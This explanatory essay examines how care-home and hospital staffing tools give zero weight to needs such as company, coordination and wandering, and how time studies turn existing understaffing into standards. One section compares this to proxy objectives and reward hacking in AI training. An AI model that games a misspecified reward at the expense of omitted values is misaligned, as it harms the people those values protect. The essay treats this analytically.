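# Objectives that give zero weight to unmeasured needs: evidence from care staffing tools

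## What does it mean to give a need zero weight?

A staffing tool is a method or computer program that converts people's care needs into staff hours. A nurse assesses each person, the tool assigns minutes to the needs on the assessment, and the manager plans the rota from the total. Care homes and hospitals use these tools because needs vary widely between people, which a flat ratio of staff to beds does not account for. A need that the tool does not count adds no minutes to the total.

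A woman in her eighties has dementia and lives in a care home. She needs help with washing and eating. Late in the afternoon she becomes frightened, and she settles when somebody sits with her for half an hour. The nurse who assesses her fills in a form with lines for eating, washing, dressing, using the toilet and getting out of bed, but no line for company. The tool adds up the minutes for the tasks on the form, the manager schedules staff to match, and nobody on the shift has half an hour to sit with her.

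The woman is invented, but people who work in care know her situation. Iduye, McArthur and colleagues (2026), in *Improving InterRAI care processes in long-term care homes*, interviewed nurses, residents and relatives at eight homes in Nova Scotia. One relative said that staff rarely came in just to chat because they were busy, and one nurse wanted a free-text box in the care plans. The study included only three relatives and three residents, so it mostly reflects nurses' views. A nurse in *Health care workers' self-perceived meaning of residential care work* said that physical tasks "appear on the timetable" and that the rest was extra work to fit in at other times. In *It Doesn't Look Like Work, but it Works*, staff on Danish psychiatric wards made a similar complaint about sitting and talking with patients, which they thought prevented self-harm.

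Many of the things nursing home staff do meet psychosocial or relational needs. In *Nursing practice in relation to older people's fundamentals of care*, observers in nursing homes counted 3,376 nursing activities and classed 26% of them as meeting physical needs, 32% psychosocial needs and 42% relational needs. They counted activities rather than minutes, so a greeting counts as much as a bath, and the shares of staff time could be quite different. When a home does not provide company, families sometimes pay for it. *Unintended Consequences of Pandemic Management Strategies on Residents and Family* describes a home in British Columbia where relatives could hire "companions" directly, though many could not afford to.

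### The places and the people

A nursing home provides nursing and personal care around the clock, mostly to older people with chronic illnesses. In Canada, more than 90% of residents have some cognitive impairment, according to *Perspectives and experiences of compassion in long-term care facilities within Canada*. Assisted living is for people who need less care. They rent a room or flat and get meals and some help with tasks such as dressing. Ontario calls these places retirement homes. *Public-Facing Communication of Health and Social Services for Older Adults* reports that the province has about 780 of them, with about 85,000 spaces, and 626 long-term care homes, with almost 80,000 beds, for people who need 24-hour nursing.

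About 1.4 million people in the United States live in assisted living, according to an industry figure in Senior Housing News' *New Washington Post Investigation Centers on Brookdale Senior Living Staffing Algorithm* (2024). The Washington Post's *Assisted living managers say an algorithm prevented hiring enough staff* (2024) reports that no federal law regulates these homes and only 13 states set a minimum level of staffing. In the other states, the operator's own calculation may be the only staffing number. Patients on hospital wards, by contrast, stay for days rather than years, and their condition can change within hours.

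In all these settings, assessments rely heavily on "activities of daily living", the basic acts of looking after one's own body, such as eating, washing, dressing, using the toilet and moving from bed to chair. In the North Dakota Department of Human Services' *Step By Step Guide to Assigning A Classification For PDPM* (2025), a manual for setting nursing home payments, the assessor grades eating, toileting, movement in bed and transfers (getting up, or moving from bed to chair) from 0, for someone who depends wholly on staff, to 4, for someone who manages more or less alone. The four grades add up to a score from 0 to 16. Scores of this kind measure acuity, or how much care a person needs.

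### Why a missing term equals a zero

An objective is a rule that ranks outcomes from worse to better. It is often a weighted sum, in which you multiply the amount of each thing that matters (each attribute) by a weight for how much it counts, then add the results. In a staffing tool, the attributes are needs and the weights are standard minutes, the fixed time the tool allots to a task or a class of patient.

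Nobody can list everything that matters about an old person's day, and some of what matters is hard to measure. So designers use a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that they optimise in place of everything they care about. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes this as a deliberate step in design. To "minimize passenger discomfort", which no instrument can read, the designer looks for measurable quantities such as a trip's length in seconds or its peak acceleration. Anything of value that the proxy leaves out is an omitted attribute.

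Suppose the woman with dementia needs 20 minutes a day for washing, 45 for meals and 30 for company. Her full need is

20 + 45 + 30 = 95 minutes,

and the form without a line for company gives

20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

If the form had a line for company and the tool allotted it zero minutes, the sum would be 20 + 45 + (0 × 1), which is still 65. It would stay at 65 however often she needed company. The forms with and without this line give the same total for every resident, so a manager who staffs to the total makes the same decisions with either. In that sense, leaving a term out of a sum is the same as giving it a coefficient of zero. In a home with 40 such residents, the missing half hours come to 20 hours a day.

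The North Dakota manual contains a real pair of this kind. It computes a "case-mix index", a number for how costly a resident is to look after, as

0.20 × speech therapy + 0.60 × nursing + 0.20 × other medical items.

A resident with component values of 1.38, 1.07 and 0.68 gets an index of 1.05. The last component is based on a table of conditions, which gives 7 points for intensive intravenous feeding, 2 for diabetes and 0 for HIV/AIDS. The manual gives no reason for the zero. Deleting that row would not change any resident's index. Loneliness has no row in the table, so it doesn't affect the index either. The one practical difference is that anyone who reads the table can see the zero for HIV/AIDS and ask about it.

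Residents may still receive care for a need that the tool gives zero weight. Staff talk to people while they dress them, and a home with spare staff time can do much of the work its tool leaves out. The zero weight starts to harm residents when an operator treats the computed staffing level as the most it will pay for.

### Unrecorded, unweighted, overridden

Between the resident and the rota there are several steps, and the half hour can disappear at more than one of them.

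An **unrecorded need** is one that the assessment never asks about. Brookdale Senior Living, the largest operator of homes for older people in the United States, uses an algorithm called Service Alignment to help staff its homes. Greg Brown, who briefly ran a Brookdale home in Denver, told The Washington Post that the algorithm did not recognise that the home had four separate buildings, and that leaving any of them unattended would be dangerous. Brookdale says the tool does account for the layout of each home. If Brown is right, the calculation left out the need for a person in every building. The complaint is much older than the software. *Making Gray Gold*, Diamond's 1992 study of nursing homes, has a chapter titled "If It's Not Charted, It Didn't Happen".

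A form can also stop recording a need that it used to record. In 2023 the standard American assessment shortened its depression interview, which now stops after two questions unless either answer points to frequent symptoms. *CMS Clarifies MDS Mood Interview Changes in RAI Manual Updates* (Skilled Nursing News, 2023) reported that two companies reviewed 2 million assessments and calculated that 18% fewer would have counted as showing depression under the new rule. Some of those residents may not have been depressed, but those who were would no longer be asked the questions that showed it.

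An **unweighted need** is recorded but adds no staff hours. Loneliness in American nursing homes is close to a pure example. Homes assess residents with the Minimum Data Set, following the *Minimum Data Set (MDS) 3.0 Resident Assessment Instrument (RAI) Manual* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Item D0700 records how often a resident feels lonely or isolated. North Dakota doesn't use that item to set a resident's payment class, but it does use depression. Among the most dependent residents in one category of complex care, depression raises the nursing value from 1.88 to 2.27, and under Medicare's version of the system it adds roughly $40 a day to the home's payment. The parallel is imperfect because these are payments rather than staff hours, although CMS has also used groups of residents from the same assessment to calculate expected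 "case-mix hours".

An **overridden need** adds hours in the tool, but a budget or cap then removes them. When Brookdale was extending Service Alignment to more homes, a senior director emailed regional managers that the algorithm would probably show some homes needing more staff, but that no home would get more than two additional full-time employees. If the tool computed five, the home would get at most two. Brookdale told Senior Housing News that Service Alignment "does not dictate staffing maximums" and that local leaders can adjust staffing as they see fit. Both statements can be true, since the limit in the email came from a person and not from the program.

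The woman with dementia sits alone in every version, but the causes and the repairs differ. A need goes unrecorded because the designers of the form did not think of it or could not turn it into a question. The tool's data contain no trace of it, so somebody has to find it by watching or asking. An unweighted need is already in the data, but repairing the problem means changing the formula, which requires deciding how many minutes loneliness is worth and who will pay for them. When a need is overridden, both the form and the formula may be fine. An auditor can find the gap by comparing the computed hours with the hours on the rota, and closing it takes money or a rule against the cap.

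The free-text box that the Nova Scotia nurse wanted shows how a repair can stop halfway. A nurse could write "needs company in the late afternoon" in it, and the need would be on record. But a staffing formula that adds up scores has no use for a sentence, so the need would go from unrecorded to unweighted and the rota would stay as it was. (The nurse wanted the box for better care plans, and for that it might work well.)

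Strictly speaking, only unrecorded needs are unmeasured. Item D0700 did measure loneliness, and somebody did compute the number of posts that the email capped.

### Low weights and bad measurements

Giving a need a small weight differs from omitting it, because the need still adds to the total. The Washington Post calculated that at one Brookdale home the algorithm allotted about 14 minutes a day of dementia-related help to each resident whom the home billed for it. That may be far too little, but each additional such resident still raises the total, and a manager who disagrees can dispute the figure. A low weight can also be a deliberate choice, since a home with a fixed budget cannot give every need its full time, and most nurses would put insulin ahead of conversation.

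Including every need in an objective does not guarantee a good one, because wrong weights can still do serious damage. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), a mathematical study of AI objectives, found conditions under which an optimiser reaches a catastrophic outcome even though its objective includes every attribute that matters, purely because it weighs them against each other wrongly. This result depends heavily on which outcomes are possible to begin with.

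Noise is a different problem from omission. In North Dakota, a resident who scores 9 out of 15 on a short memory test can fall into a different class from one who scores 10. For a physically able resident with no other qualifying condition, that one point moves the nursing value from 0.62 to 0.94. A resident who slept badly might lose the point one day and regain it the next. The error is large for him, but such errors should roughly cancel across a whole home, provided they fall both ways. Errors from omitting a need don't cancel because they are always in the same direction.

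Some errors that look random are more like omissions. At a Brookdale home near Fort Worth, residents often could not undress, shower and dress again in the 20 minutes that the tool allotted. Former managers said that a shower can take two or three times as long for people with dementia, who may refuse to undress in front of a carer they do not remember. The tool gives showering a weight, but that weight leaves out the extra time these residents need, so a home with many of them will be short of staff time every day.

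### The same sum in machine learning

AI developers write objectives of the same form. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, defines an objective function as the "mathematical specification of what the system is meant to optimise or achieve". In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, this specification is a reward function. It gives each action a number, and training makes high-scoring actions more common. For large language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a proxy reward that developers build from human ratings, labels by other AI models or automatic checks. They use it in place of a true objective that nobody can observe. The proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective.

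When a staffing tool omits a need, it can easily fail to distinguish between rotas that residents would rank differently. For example, two rotas may both cover washing and meals, but only one leaves time for company. Residents would prefer that one, but the tool scores the two as equal, so the cheaper one is chosen.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of software that recommends posts and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their true objective is the unweighted sum of the four. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, the objective the software optimises. Diversity and well-being are "unmentioned attributes", with a coefficient of zero.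 The paper proves that if optimising such a proxy settles at a final state, the unmentioned attributes end at their minimum.

Noisy feedback is also a different problem from an omitted need. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) identifies noisy or inconsistent human feedback as one source of a faulty reward, and proposes learning less from cases where the reward is likely to be far off. That could help when raters disagree, but if no rater ever considered an attribute, there may be no disagreement to notice. A reward can also include something irrelevant. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a faulty reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature that raters happened to favour. A reward can have both a spurious term and a missing one, and removing the first does not restore the second.

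The general warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which the same paper gives as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". It is a tendency with exceptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a correlation between a proxy and a goal does not prove that maximising one will maximise the other, but that not every proxy becomes harmful when it is optimised. Minutes of washing and dressing might be quite a good guide to the quality of care across homes where managers staff by judgement, but a poor one across homes where they set staffing to match those minutes exactly.

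## How does a staffing tool turn needs into hours?

Take a care home that has 30 residents and must decide how many carers to put on the day shift. From the nurse's assessments, the tool works out each resident's standard minutes, either by adding up tasks or by placing the resident in a group with an average time. Suppose the minutes average 80 per resident for the shift. The home then needs

30 × 80 = 2,400 minutes = 40 hours

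of care. A carer on an eight-hour shift with a half-hour break has 7.5 productive hours, the hours in which they can actually look after people, so the shift needs

40 ÷ 7.5 = 5.33 carers.

The manager has to round this to a whole number of carers. Five carers supply 37.5 hours a day, which is 2.5 hours short even if nobody is off sick, and six supply 45. Filling five places every day takes 262.5 hours a week. If staff have contracts for 37.5 hours a week and lose a fifth of that to holidays, sickness and training, each works 30 hours a week on average, so the home must employ 8.75 people. A sixth place would cost another 1.75 salaries, which gives the manager a strong reason to round down.

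Now suppose ten of the residents have dementia and each needs 20 minutes more for a shower than the tool allots. That adds 200 minutes, so the real need is 43.3 hours and five carers fall 5.8 hours short of it. The tool still gives 40 hours, so a manager who compares the rota with the tool sees a gap of 2.5 hours, less than half the real one.

### Adding up tasks

Task-time tools assign a set number of minutes to each care task. William Thoms developed one such tool, Management Minutes, at a nursing home in New Hampshire in the 1970s. *Appropriateness of Minimum Nurse Staffing Ratios in Nursing Homes*, a 2000 report to Congress by HCFA (now CMS), describes the method. Once a month, a reviewer checked each resident's chart for 18 needs, such as help with dressing, feeding or incontinence. Each need had a fixed time of between 10 and 90 minutes a day. The reviewer added up the minutes for each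 resident's needs, and the sum across all residents gave the unit's hours. The reviewer used only the charts and did not have to meet the residents.

Other tools of this kind are much longer. Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2020), in *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools*, reviewed research on hospital tools and found some with more than 200 elements. Brookdale's Service Alignment also allots time by task, such as 20 minutes for a shower. Tools that take more into account tend to give higher totals. Griffiths and colleagues describe one comparison in which a new tool with extra categories of care and revised timings gave twice the nursing requirement of the simpler tool already in use.

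### Sorting people into groups

Classification tools put each person in a group of people with similar needs and give everyone in the group the same average time, instead of listing the jobs each person needs done. The best-known American example is the Resource Utilization Groups, or RUG, which Medicare began using in 1998 to set nursing home payments. The third version had 44 groups. In the timings HCFA published for it, a resident in the lightest group took 131 minutes of nursing time a day and a resident in the heaviest took 434. The average was 250 minutes, of which staff spent 149 on particular residents and the rest on work such as running the unit.

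CMS later used the fourth version, with 66 groups, to calculate the hours implied by a home's case mix, which is the combination of its residents' acuity levels. *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) explains that CMS placed every resident in a group for each day of the quarter, multiplied the number of residents in each group by that group's time, added up the results and divided by the number of resident-days. Until April 2019 CMS called the result the home's "expected hours". It now uses "case-mix hours", which sounds less like a standard the home should meet.

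Medicare replaced RUG for payment in 2019 with the Patient-Driven Payment Model (PDPM), the system in North Dakota's manual. *The Need for an Economically Feasible Nursing Home Staffing Regulation* (Bowblis, 2022) notes that the change came with an admission that payment incentives had largely driven the RUG codes. PDPM is still in use, and HFMA's *FY 2027 Skilled Nursing Facility PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) covers its case-mix adjustment for the coming year. CMS has also moved its staffing ratings to a PDPM-based method, and its *QSO-24-14-NH* (2024) set the first results for 31 July 2024.

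Unlike a task list, a group average allows some time for company if staff in the original study sat and talked with residents, because those minutes went into the average. But every resident in the group is allotted the same amount. A resident who needs an hour of company adds no more to the home's total hours than one who prefers to be left alone, and a home with frightened residents gets the same hours as one with calm residents who have the same physical needs.

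### Scores on hospital wards

Most hospital tools also sort patients, but nurses repeat the assessment much more often. A form from Healthcare Improvement Scotland, *Adult in patient tool and Small Wards Data Capture template* (2026), gives 4 points to a patient who needs constant nursing attention and 1 point to a patient who needs it twice a day or less, then adds points for washing, dressing and other care. A patient with a total below 8 is in the lowest dependency class. The highest class is for patients who need somebody with them all the time.

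The Safer Nursing Care Tool is the most widely used staffing tool in England. *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data* (Meredith, Saville and colleagues, 2025) describes its five levels, from stable patients at level 0 to patients with several failing organs at level 3. Level 1b, for patients who are stable but depend heavily on nurses, accounted for 59% of assessments on general and high-care wards at the hospital studied. Each level has a multiplier, which is the number of full-time posts needed to look after one such patient around the clock and already includes cover for holidays and sickness. Assessments at this hospital averaged 1.64 posts per patient, so a ward of 20 patients would need about 33 posts.

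Hospitals first used the tool twice a year to decide how many nurses to employ. Many now use its levels up to three times a day to decide where to send nurses. CHFT's *Changes to Safecare categories to match SNCT from Monday 1 April 2024* (2024), a notice to staff at one NHS trust, announced that this daily reporting would include new categories for patients who need one or two members of staff to themselves.

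Meredith and colleagues estimate that scoring a 30-bed ward three times a day could occupy a senior nurse for up to half an hour, not counting data entry. They built a statistical model that estimates the ward's score from the hospital's existing electronic records, such as patients' ages, diagnoses and first set of vital signs. Its estimates were off by 4.9% on average, or between one and two posts on a ward of 20. It underestimated most on a surgical high-care unit and a kidney transplant unit, where errors could do the most harm. The model was also trained on nurses' scores from the existing tool, so it cannot account for needs that the tool leaves out.

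Researchers elsewhere already combine electronic records with acuity scores. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 hospital study, linked patients' records to a system with ten acuity levels, each equal to a number of registered-nurse hours per day. It then compared those hours with the hours available. *A Six-Month Observational Study of Nursing Workload* (Cerela-Boltunova and Millere, 2026) used a score in which 100 points correspond to one nurse for 24 hours. Patients in 14 Latvian intensive care units averaged 65.45 points, or about 15.7 hours of nursing a day.

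### Where the minutes come from

Some standard minutes are estimates by experienced staff. Thoms told HCFA that senior nurses had estimated his standard minutes, and that the estimates were generally accurate when he checked them. Griffiths and colleagues found that many tools that look objective rely wholly or partly on expert consensus, probably because a reliable average takes so much observation. Times for even a single task vary a lot. In a Belgian study in their review, the middle half of the times for settling a bedridden patient ran from 5 to almost 26 minutes.

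The alternative is a time study, in which researchers time staff at work. *Strategic Optimization of Nurse-Patient Ratios Across Units and Shifts* (2026) describes a small one at a teaching hospital. Nurses answered ten yes-or-no questions about each patient, and the total put the patient in one of three classes. Observers watched nurses on every shift to find the average care time for each class. HCFA's far larger American studies, in 1995 and 1997, covered 3,933 residents and recorded every activity of 30 seconds or more that staff carried out for a particular resident over 48 hours. Even so, one of the 44 groups contained only one resident.

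The next national study was the Staff Time and Resource Intensity Verification project, or STRIVE, which supplied the minutes for the fourth version of RUG. Its teams visited 205 homes in 15 states in 2006 and 2007 and collected data on more than 9,000 residents. CMS's *Time Study (STRIVE)* gives a reason for the project: CMS had come to believe that its own payment system had changed how homes cared for people and how much staff time they used. Those payments were based on the old timings, so the new timings would record care that the old ones had helped to shape.

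The sample was only partly random, as CMS's *STRIVE Final Report Phase I Sampling Methodology* explains. The 15 states were those that could provide volunteers to supervise the work. Within each state, the designers first removed the worst 5% of homes on a set of quality measures and the worst 5% on inspection results, together 5% to 10% of homes. They drew homes at random from the rest, let local officials remove any others known to be very poor, and approached the remainder until enough agreed to take part. In large homes they studied only some units, usually close together, with up to about 50 residents in total.

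### Care that nobody gave

The designers removed the worst homes because such homes probably had too few staff, which could distort the link between residents' needs and staff time. They had seen a problem that affects every study of this kind:

observed minutes = needed minutes − minutes of care left undone.

In the home with 30 residents, the real need was 43.3 hours, or 87 minutes per resident. Five carers work 37.5 hours in total, so a researcher who times them all day can record at most 75 minutes per resident. If those 75 minutes become the new standard, the tool computes 37.5 hours, or exactly five carers, and no longer shows a shortage even though the residents' needs are the same. If the home then lost a carer and someone repeated the study, the standard would fall to 60 minutes and the tool would show that four carers were enough.

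Deriving hours from a study of current staffing is circular, because the study treats the existing level of staffing as evidence of the level residents need. This affects group-average tools and task-time tools differently. A group average includes everything staff did in a day, so a walk that never took place counts as zero minutes. A task-time tool can avoid this if it times only the walks that took place and allots that time to every resident who needs one. Its times would still be too short if the staff were hurried.

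Leaving out bad homes helps, and other studies have tried something similar. The Shelford Group's *Safer Nursing Care Tool* (2013) explains that the developers recalibrated the tool's multipliers with data from 1,000 wards that had reached a set quality rating. The 1997 American study required homes to pass an expert review and to provide more than 110 minutes of direct nursing per resident each day. HCFA was unimpressed by some of the study's criteria, such as the requirement that a home be at least 40% full, when the average home was about 85% full. It concluded that there appeared to be no evidence linking the recorded times to how residents fared.

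Removing the bottom tenth also works only if care goes undone mainly in the bottom tenth. Bowblis compared total staffing at almost 55,000 inspections between 2014 and 2018 with the minutes from the 1995 and 1997 studies, and found that it was below that benchmark in 60% of them. If staffing was similar in 2006, many ordinary homes in the STRIVE sample would have been short of staff too. STRIVE did produce lower times than the earlier studies. Homes might have become more efficient, or they might have been leaving more care undone, and it is impossible to tell which from the timings alone. Some times could also be too high, since staff may take extra care when somebody is timing them and a well-staffed home may spend longer on a task than it needs to.

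The federal star ratings would not expose a shortage that all homes shared. CMS adjusts each home's reported hours with the formula

adjusted hours = (reported hours ÷ case-mix hours) × national average,

where the national average is the mean of all homes' case-mix hours. If the study had missed a fifth of the care in every group, each home's case-mix hours would be a fifth too low, but so would the national average, and the two errors would cancel exactly. The formula compares homes fairly well with each other, but it can't show that all of them have too few staff. Bowblis points out that the studies' purpose was to set payments, and for dividing money between homes a shared error matters much less.

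A tool can avoid this circularity by starting from the care that should happen. In the second half of HCFA's study, Schnelle and colleagues chose five kinds of care with evidence of benefit, including help with eating and regular trips to the toilet. They estimated how long each takes, how many residents need it and how often, and calculated staffing from that. They considered the result a lower bound because they had assumed very efficient scheduling. The method also requires that somebody has already specified, tested and timed the care, and the researchers "reluctantly" left out efforts to reduce agitation or improve mood. More recently, researchers for Abt Associates' *NH Staffing Study Final Report* (2023) observed more than 8,000 instances of clinical care to measure how long common tasks take.

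### What a daily total hides

Residents can be left waiting even when the total hours are correct, because their needs are not spread evenly through the day. Suppose that all 30 residents want to get up, wash and have breakfast between seven and nine in the morning, and that each needs 25 minutes of help. That takes 12.5 hours, but five carers can provide only 10 in that time, so about six residents will still be in bed at nine. A sixth carer would raise the day's supply to 45 hours, above the 43.3 needed, but the early morning would still be half an hour short because the spare time comes in the middle of the afternoon.

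Calls for help are harder still because nobody can schedule them. With six carers and 43.3 hours of work, each carer is busy 96% of the time. If each is busy independently of the others, the chance that all six are occupied when a resident rings is 0.96 to the sixth power, or about 80%. With eight carers it would be about 7%. Real carers tend to be busy at the same times, so the wait at breakfast would be worse than this. On a spreadsheet, however, eight carers supply 60 hours for 43.3 hours of work, so a manager looking for savings would conclude that two of them aren't needed.

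Griffiths and colleagues found that tools generally match staff to average demand, without any test of whether that is the right target. The average may well be too low for hospital wards, which are often nearly full and occasionally quite empty. The quiet days pull the average below demand on a typical day, so a ward staffed to the average is short more than half the time. Two modelling studies in their review concluded that the best staffing level was above the average. In one, the extra staff saved money overall because they could help on wards that were short.

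Averages can also miss work that belongs to no particular class of patient. Each admission or discharge takes nursing time, but being newly admitted doesn't change a patient's acuity class. The Safer Nursing Care Tool partly accounts for this by using higher multipliers for admission units. Ketzer, Musy and colleagues found in *Nurse-perceived workload, staffing, and patient turnover* that turnover and staffing had the strongest links with the workload nurses reported, even in a well-resourced health system.

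### The case for using one anyway

Without a tool, a manager relies on a flat ratio, professional judgement or last year's budget. Judgement can work well, and Griffiths and colleagues found no evidence that replacing it with a tool leads to better care. But they found ample evidence that people's sense of how many staff they need is anchored to how many they have had. A tool applies the same questions to every patient, so wards with similar patients get similar staffing figures. It also gives a nurse who thinks a ward is short-staffed a figure to take to the finance director.

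The Francis Inquiry investigated appalling care at a hospital in Mid Staffordshire, found that low staffing had contributed significantly to it, and called for evidence-based tools to establish the minimum staff that each service needs. English regulators now measure hospital trusts against the Safer Nursing Care Tool, according to NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Safer Nursing Care Tool*. The rule for American nursing homes is weaker, because federal regulations require "sufficient" nursing staff without giving a number. Of the homes in Bowblis's data that fell below the benchmark, inspectors cited only about 3% for insufficient staff.

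Campaigners for residents have therefore adopted the same calculation. Consumer Voice's *Staffing to Acuity to Meet Resident Needs* (2025) assigns an expected staffing level to every PDPM group, from 3.48 to 7.68 hours per resident per day, so anyone can compare a home's actual hours with the hours its residents' assessments imply. LTCCC's *Case Mix Index Methodology for Determining Expected Nursing Home Staffing Levels* (2025) argues for standards based on residents' needs instead of national averages. These benchmarks also draw on time studies, so they are partly circular too. An earlier proposal by some of the same researchers used the timings from the 1990s, partly because they were higher than STRIVE's. Bowblis estimated that meeting that proposal's benchmark would have cost American homes at least $4.9 billion a year, which most could not have paid without more public money.

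The estimated hours also depend heavily on which tool is used, even though each tool gives a precise-looking figure. When researchers applied five systems to the same 256 hospital patients, the results ranged from 6.65 to 11.18 hours of nursing per patient per day. The systems ranked the patients' care needs in largely the same order, but on a ward of 30 patients the highest and lowest estimates would differ by 136 hours a day, or about 18 shifts.

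Staffing below a tool's recommended level is a warning sign, but reaching that level is much weaker evidence that a ward has enough staff. In one English hospital trust, patients had a 9% higher risk of death when registered-nurse staffing was below the level planned with the Safer Nursing Care Tool. The same study found no threshold at the recommended level, and the risk kept falling as nurses were added. In Finland, hospitals calibrate their tool to the workload that nurses rate as optimal, yet patients did even better on wards with more staff than that workload required.

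## Which needs do the tools leave out?

Patients may do better when staffing exceeds the level a tool recommends because the extra staff have time for work the tool does not count. Nurses and researchers have documented many examples, from comforting patients to keeping watch on a ward of single rooms. Most of this work has a score in at least one tool, so the omissions seem to come more from designers' choices than from limits on what a form can include.

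### Comfort, emotional support and teaching

A nurse who uses the Safer Nursing Care Tool may choose a higher level because a patient is frightened, but the record shows only the level, not the reason. *Understanding Socio‐Material Relations in Nurse Staffing Systems* (Allen, Strange and colleagues, 2025) used interviews and observation to study staffing at six NHS organisations, and found that the Welsh Levels of Care Tool works in much the same way. Neither tool records patients' needs for conversation, emotional support or teaching about their illness.

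Other hospital tools do record emotional needs. Griffiths and colleagues describe "indicator" tools, in which nurses rate each patient on several factors, and these can include a need for emotional support or education. *Nursing workloads and activity in critical care* (2018), a review of tools for intensive care, found one group that takes psychosocial factors into account. Griffiths and colleagues also report that designers sometimes drop items with weak measurement properties, such as those that two nurses score differently for the same patient, even when nurses consider them important. This probably affects emotional needs more than physical ones, because two nurses will agree more readily on whether a patient can walk than on whether he is lonely.

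Leaving out needs matters most on psychiatric wards, where conversation can be the main treatment. *Assessment of nursing workload in adult psychiatric inpatient units* identifies the workload from psychotherapeutic care as the great challenge for staffing tools on these wards.

American nursing homes record depression as well as loneliness, but depression counts only for some residents. Under North Dakota Health and Human Services' *ND PDPM Classification Manual* (2026), it raises the nursing value in three of the six categories, all of them for residents with particular medical conditions or treatments. A depressed resident who has dementia but none of these conditions or treatments gets the same value as she would without depression, so the classification gives her depression no weight.

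### Wandering, falls and refusing care

The North Dakota manual includes a category for residents who wander or refuse care, but assessors consider this behaviour for few of them. An assessor works through six categories in order and stops at the first that fits. The behaviour category is fifth, so the assessor has already classified residents with a qualifying medical condition. The assessor then skips the behaviour category for anyone who scores below 11 out of 16 for physical function. Residents who score 9 or less out of 15 on the memory test enter the category on that score alone, without the assessor considering their behaviour.

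Frequent wandering can therefore change a resident's value only if the resident is fairly able, has no qualifying condition and has a fairly good memory. People who wander usually have dementia, so for many of them the wandering is recorded but adds nothing to their value. The same is true of refusing care, although a carer may spend half an hour coaxing someone into the bathroom. These values set payments, but CMS now bases its staffing ratings on the same classification. Task-time tools can also miss the time spent coaxing, which former Brookdale managers complained about when describing the 20 minutes allotted for a shower.

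A confused hospital patient who keeps getting up may need a staff member beside her all day. A ward manager told Allen and colleagues that three patients on the ward needed one-to-one care and that the Safer Nursing Care Tool did not reflect this. The researchers finished collecting data in March 2023, before the tool's designers released a new version later that year. The new version has levels for one-to-one and two-to-one care, according to Shelford Group's *Improving adult inpatient wards and adult acute assessment units*. In Scotland, Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *HSP Detailed Recommendation 1 Nurse to 1 Patient Ratio Calculation January 2025* (2025) aims to standardise the hours that the country's various tools allot to a patient who needs one-to-one care.

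The designers repaired an omission by adding new levels, but these cover only patients who have staff to themselves. *Implementing recommended falls prevention practices for older patients in hospitals in England* describes wards where one nurse or assistant stays in a bay, usually of four beds, to watch all the patients in it. None of these patients has a staff member to themselves, so the new levels do not apply to them.

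### Coordination and the building

Nurses also arrange tests, chase results, brief colleagues and organise discharges. Allen and colleagues note that this work takes up a substantial part of a registered nurse's day and that the English and Welsh assessments both leave it out. An American study in Griffiths and colleagues' review suggests that overlooking the work of admissions and discharges can be dangerous. A patient's risk of death rose by 2% with each shift that was eight or more hours short of a tool's target. It also rose with shifts of unusually high patient turnover, which probably created work that the target did not include.

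These tools don't record coordination, but they still allow some time for it. The Safer Nursing Care Tool's multipliers are based on averages that include work away from the bedside, and most other tools add a fixed percentage. Neither method gives extra hours to a ward with twice the usual amount of coordination.

Few tools consider the building, according to Griffiths and colleagues, although long corridors add walking time and closed doors make patients harder to watch. In *Present but Absent*, nurses at a hospital with only single rooms described finding patients alone after falls and cardiac arrests. *Nurses' perceptions of the transition to 100% single-occupancy patient rooms* found that nurses at a Dutch hospital rated monitoring and safety as worse after the move, but their opinion had improved more than a year later. In Australia, *Comparison of experiences of nursing staff and patients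 before and after move* found that nurses complained of poor visibility and time wasted looking for colleagues, yet their ratings of patient safety did not change and their ratings of care delivery rose. This evidence is opinion rather than measured hours, so a designer cannot use it to work out how many minutes to add for a single room. The 2023 English version does now have a separate section for wards made up of single rooms.

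### What nurses drop when time runs out

Another way to look for omissions is to ask staff what they leave undone. Researchers use the term "missed care" for care that staff judged necessary but gave late or not at all. *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of nursing care left undone in European hospitals* (Ausserhofer, Zander and colleagues, 2013) reports on RN4CAST, a survey of 33,659 nurses in 488 hospitals across 12 countries. Nurses ticked which of 13 listed activities had been necessary on their last shift but left undone for lack of time.

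Nurses most often left out comforting or talking with patients (53%), followed by updating care plans (42%) and teaching patients and families (41%). Only 27% of nurses had left out adequate surveillance of patients, 10% pain management and 9% treatments and procedures. Ausserhofer and colleagues suggest that nurses protect the tasks whose omission would cause immediate physical harm, and leave out those that take a long time or whose length is hard to estimate.

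It is also hard to assign a standard number of minutes to a task of unpredictable length. This unpredictability could lead a designer to leave conversation out of a tool and a nurse to leave it out of a shift, without either omission causing the other.

A different questionnaire, MISSCARE, produces a different order. It lists 24 items of hospital care, and nurses rate how often each is missed. Among the 676 Greek nurses in *Prevalence and Predictors of Missed Nursing Care in Greek Public Hospitals* (2026), turning patients every two hours was missed most often, followed by walking, washing and mouth care, with emotional support fifth. Walking came first in a Romanian pilot, *Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Preliminary Psychometric Evaluation of the Romanian Version* (2026), where 55% of nurses said it was missed at least occasionally, and in *Examining the Relationship Between Hospital Nurses'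 Structural Empowerment, Missed Nursing Care* (2025), at 80%. In *Predictive analysis of the relationship between nurses' attitudes toward patient safety* (2025), nurses most often missed conferences with other professions, a form of coordination.

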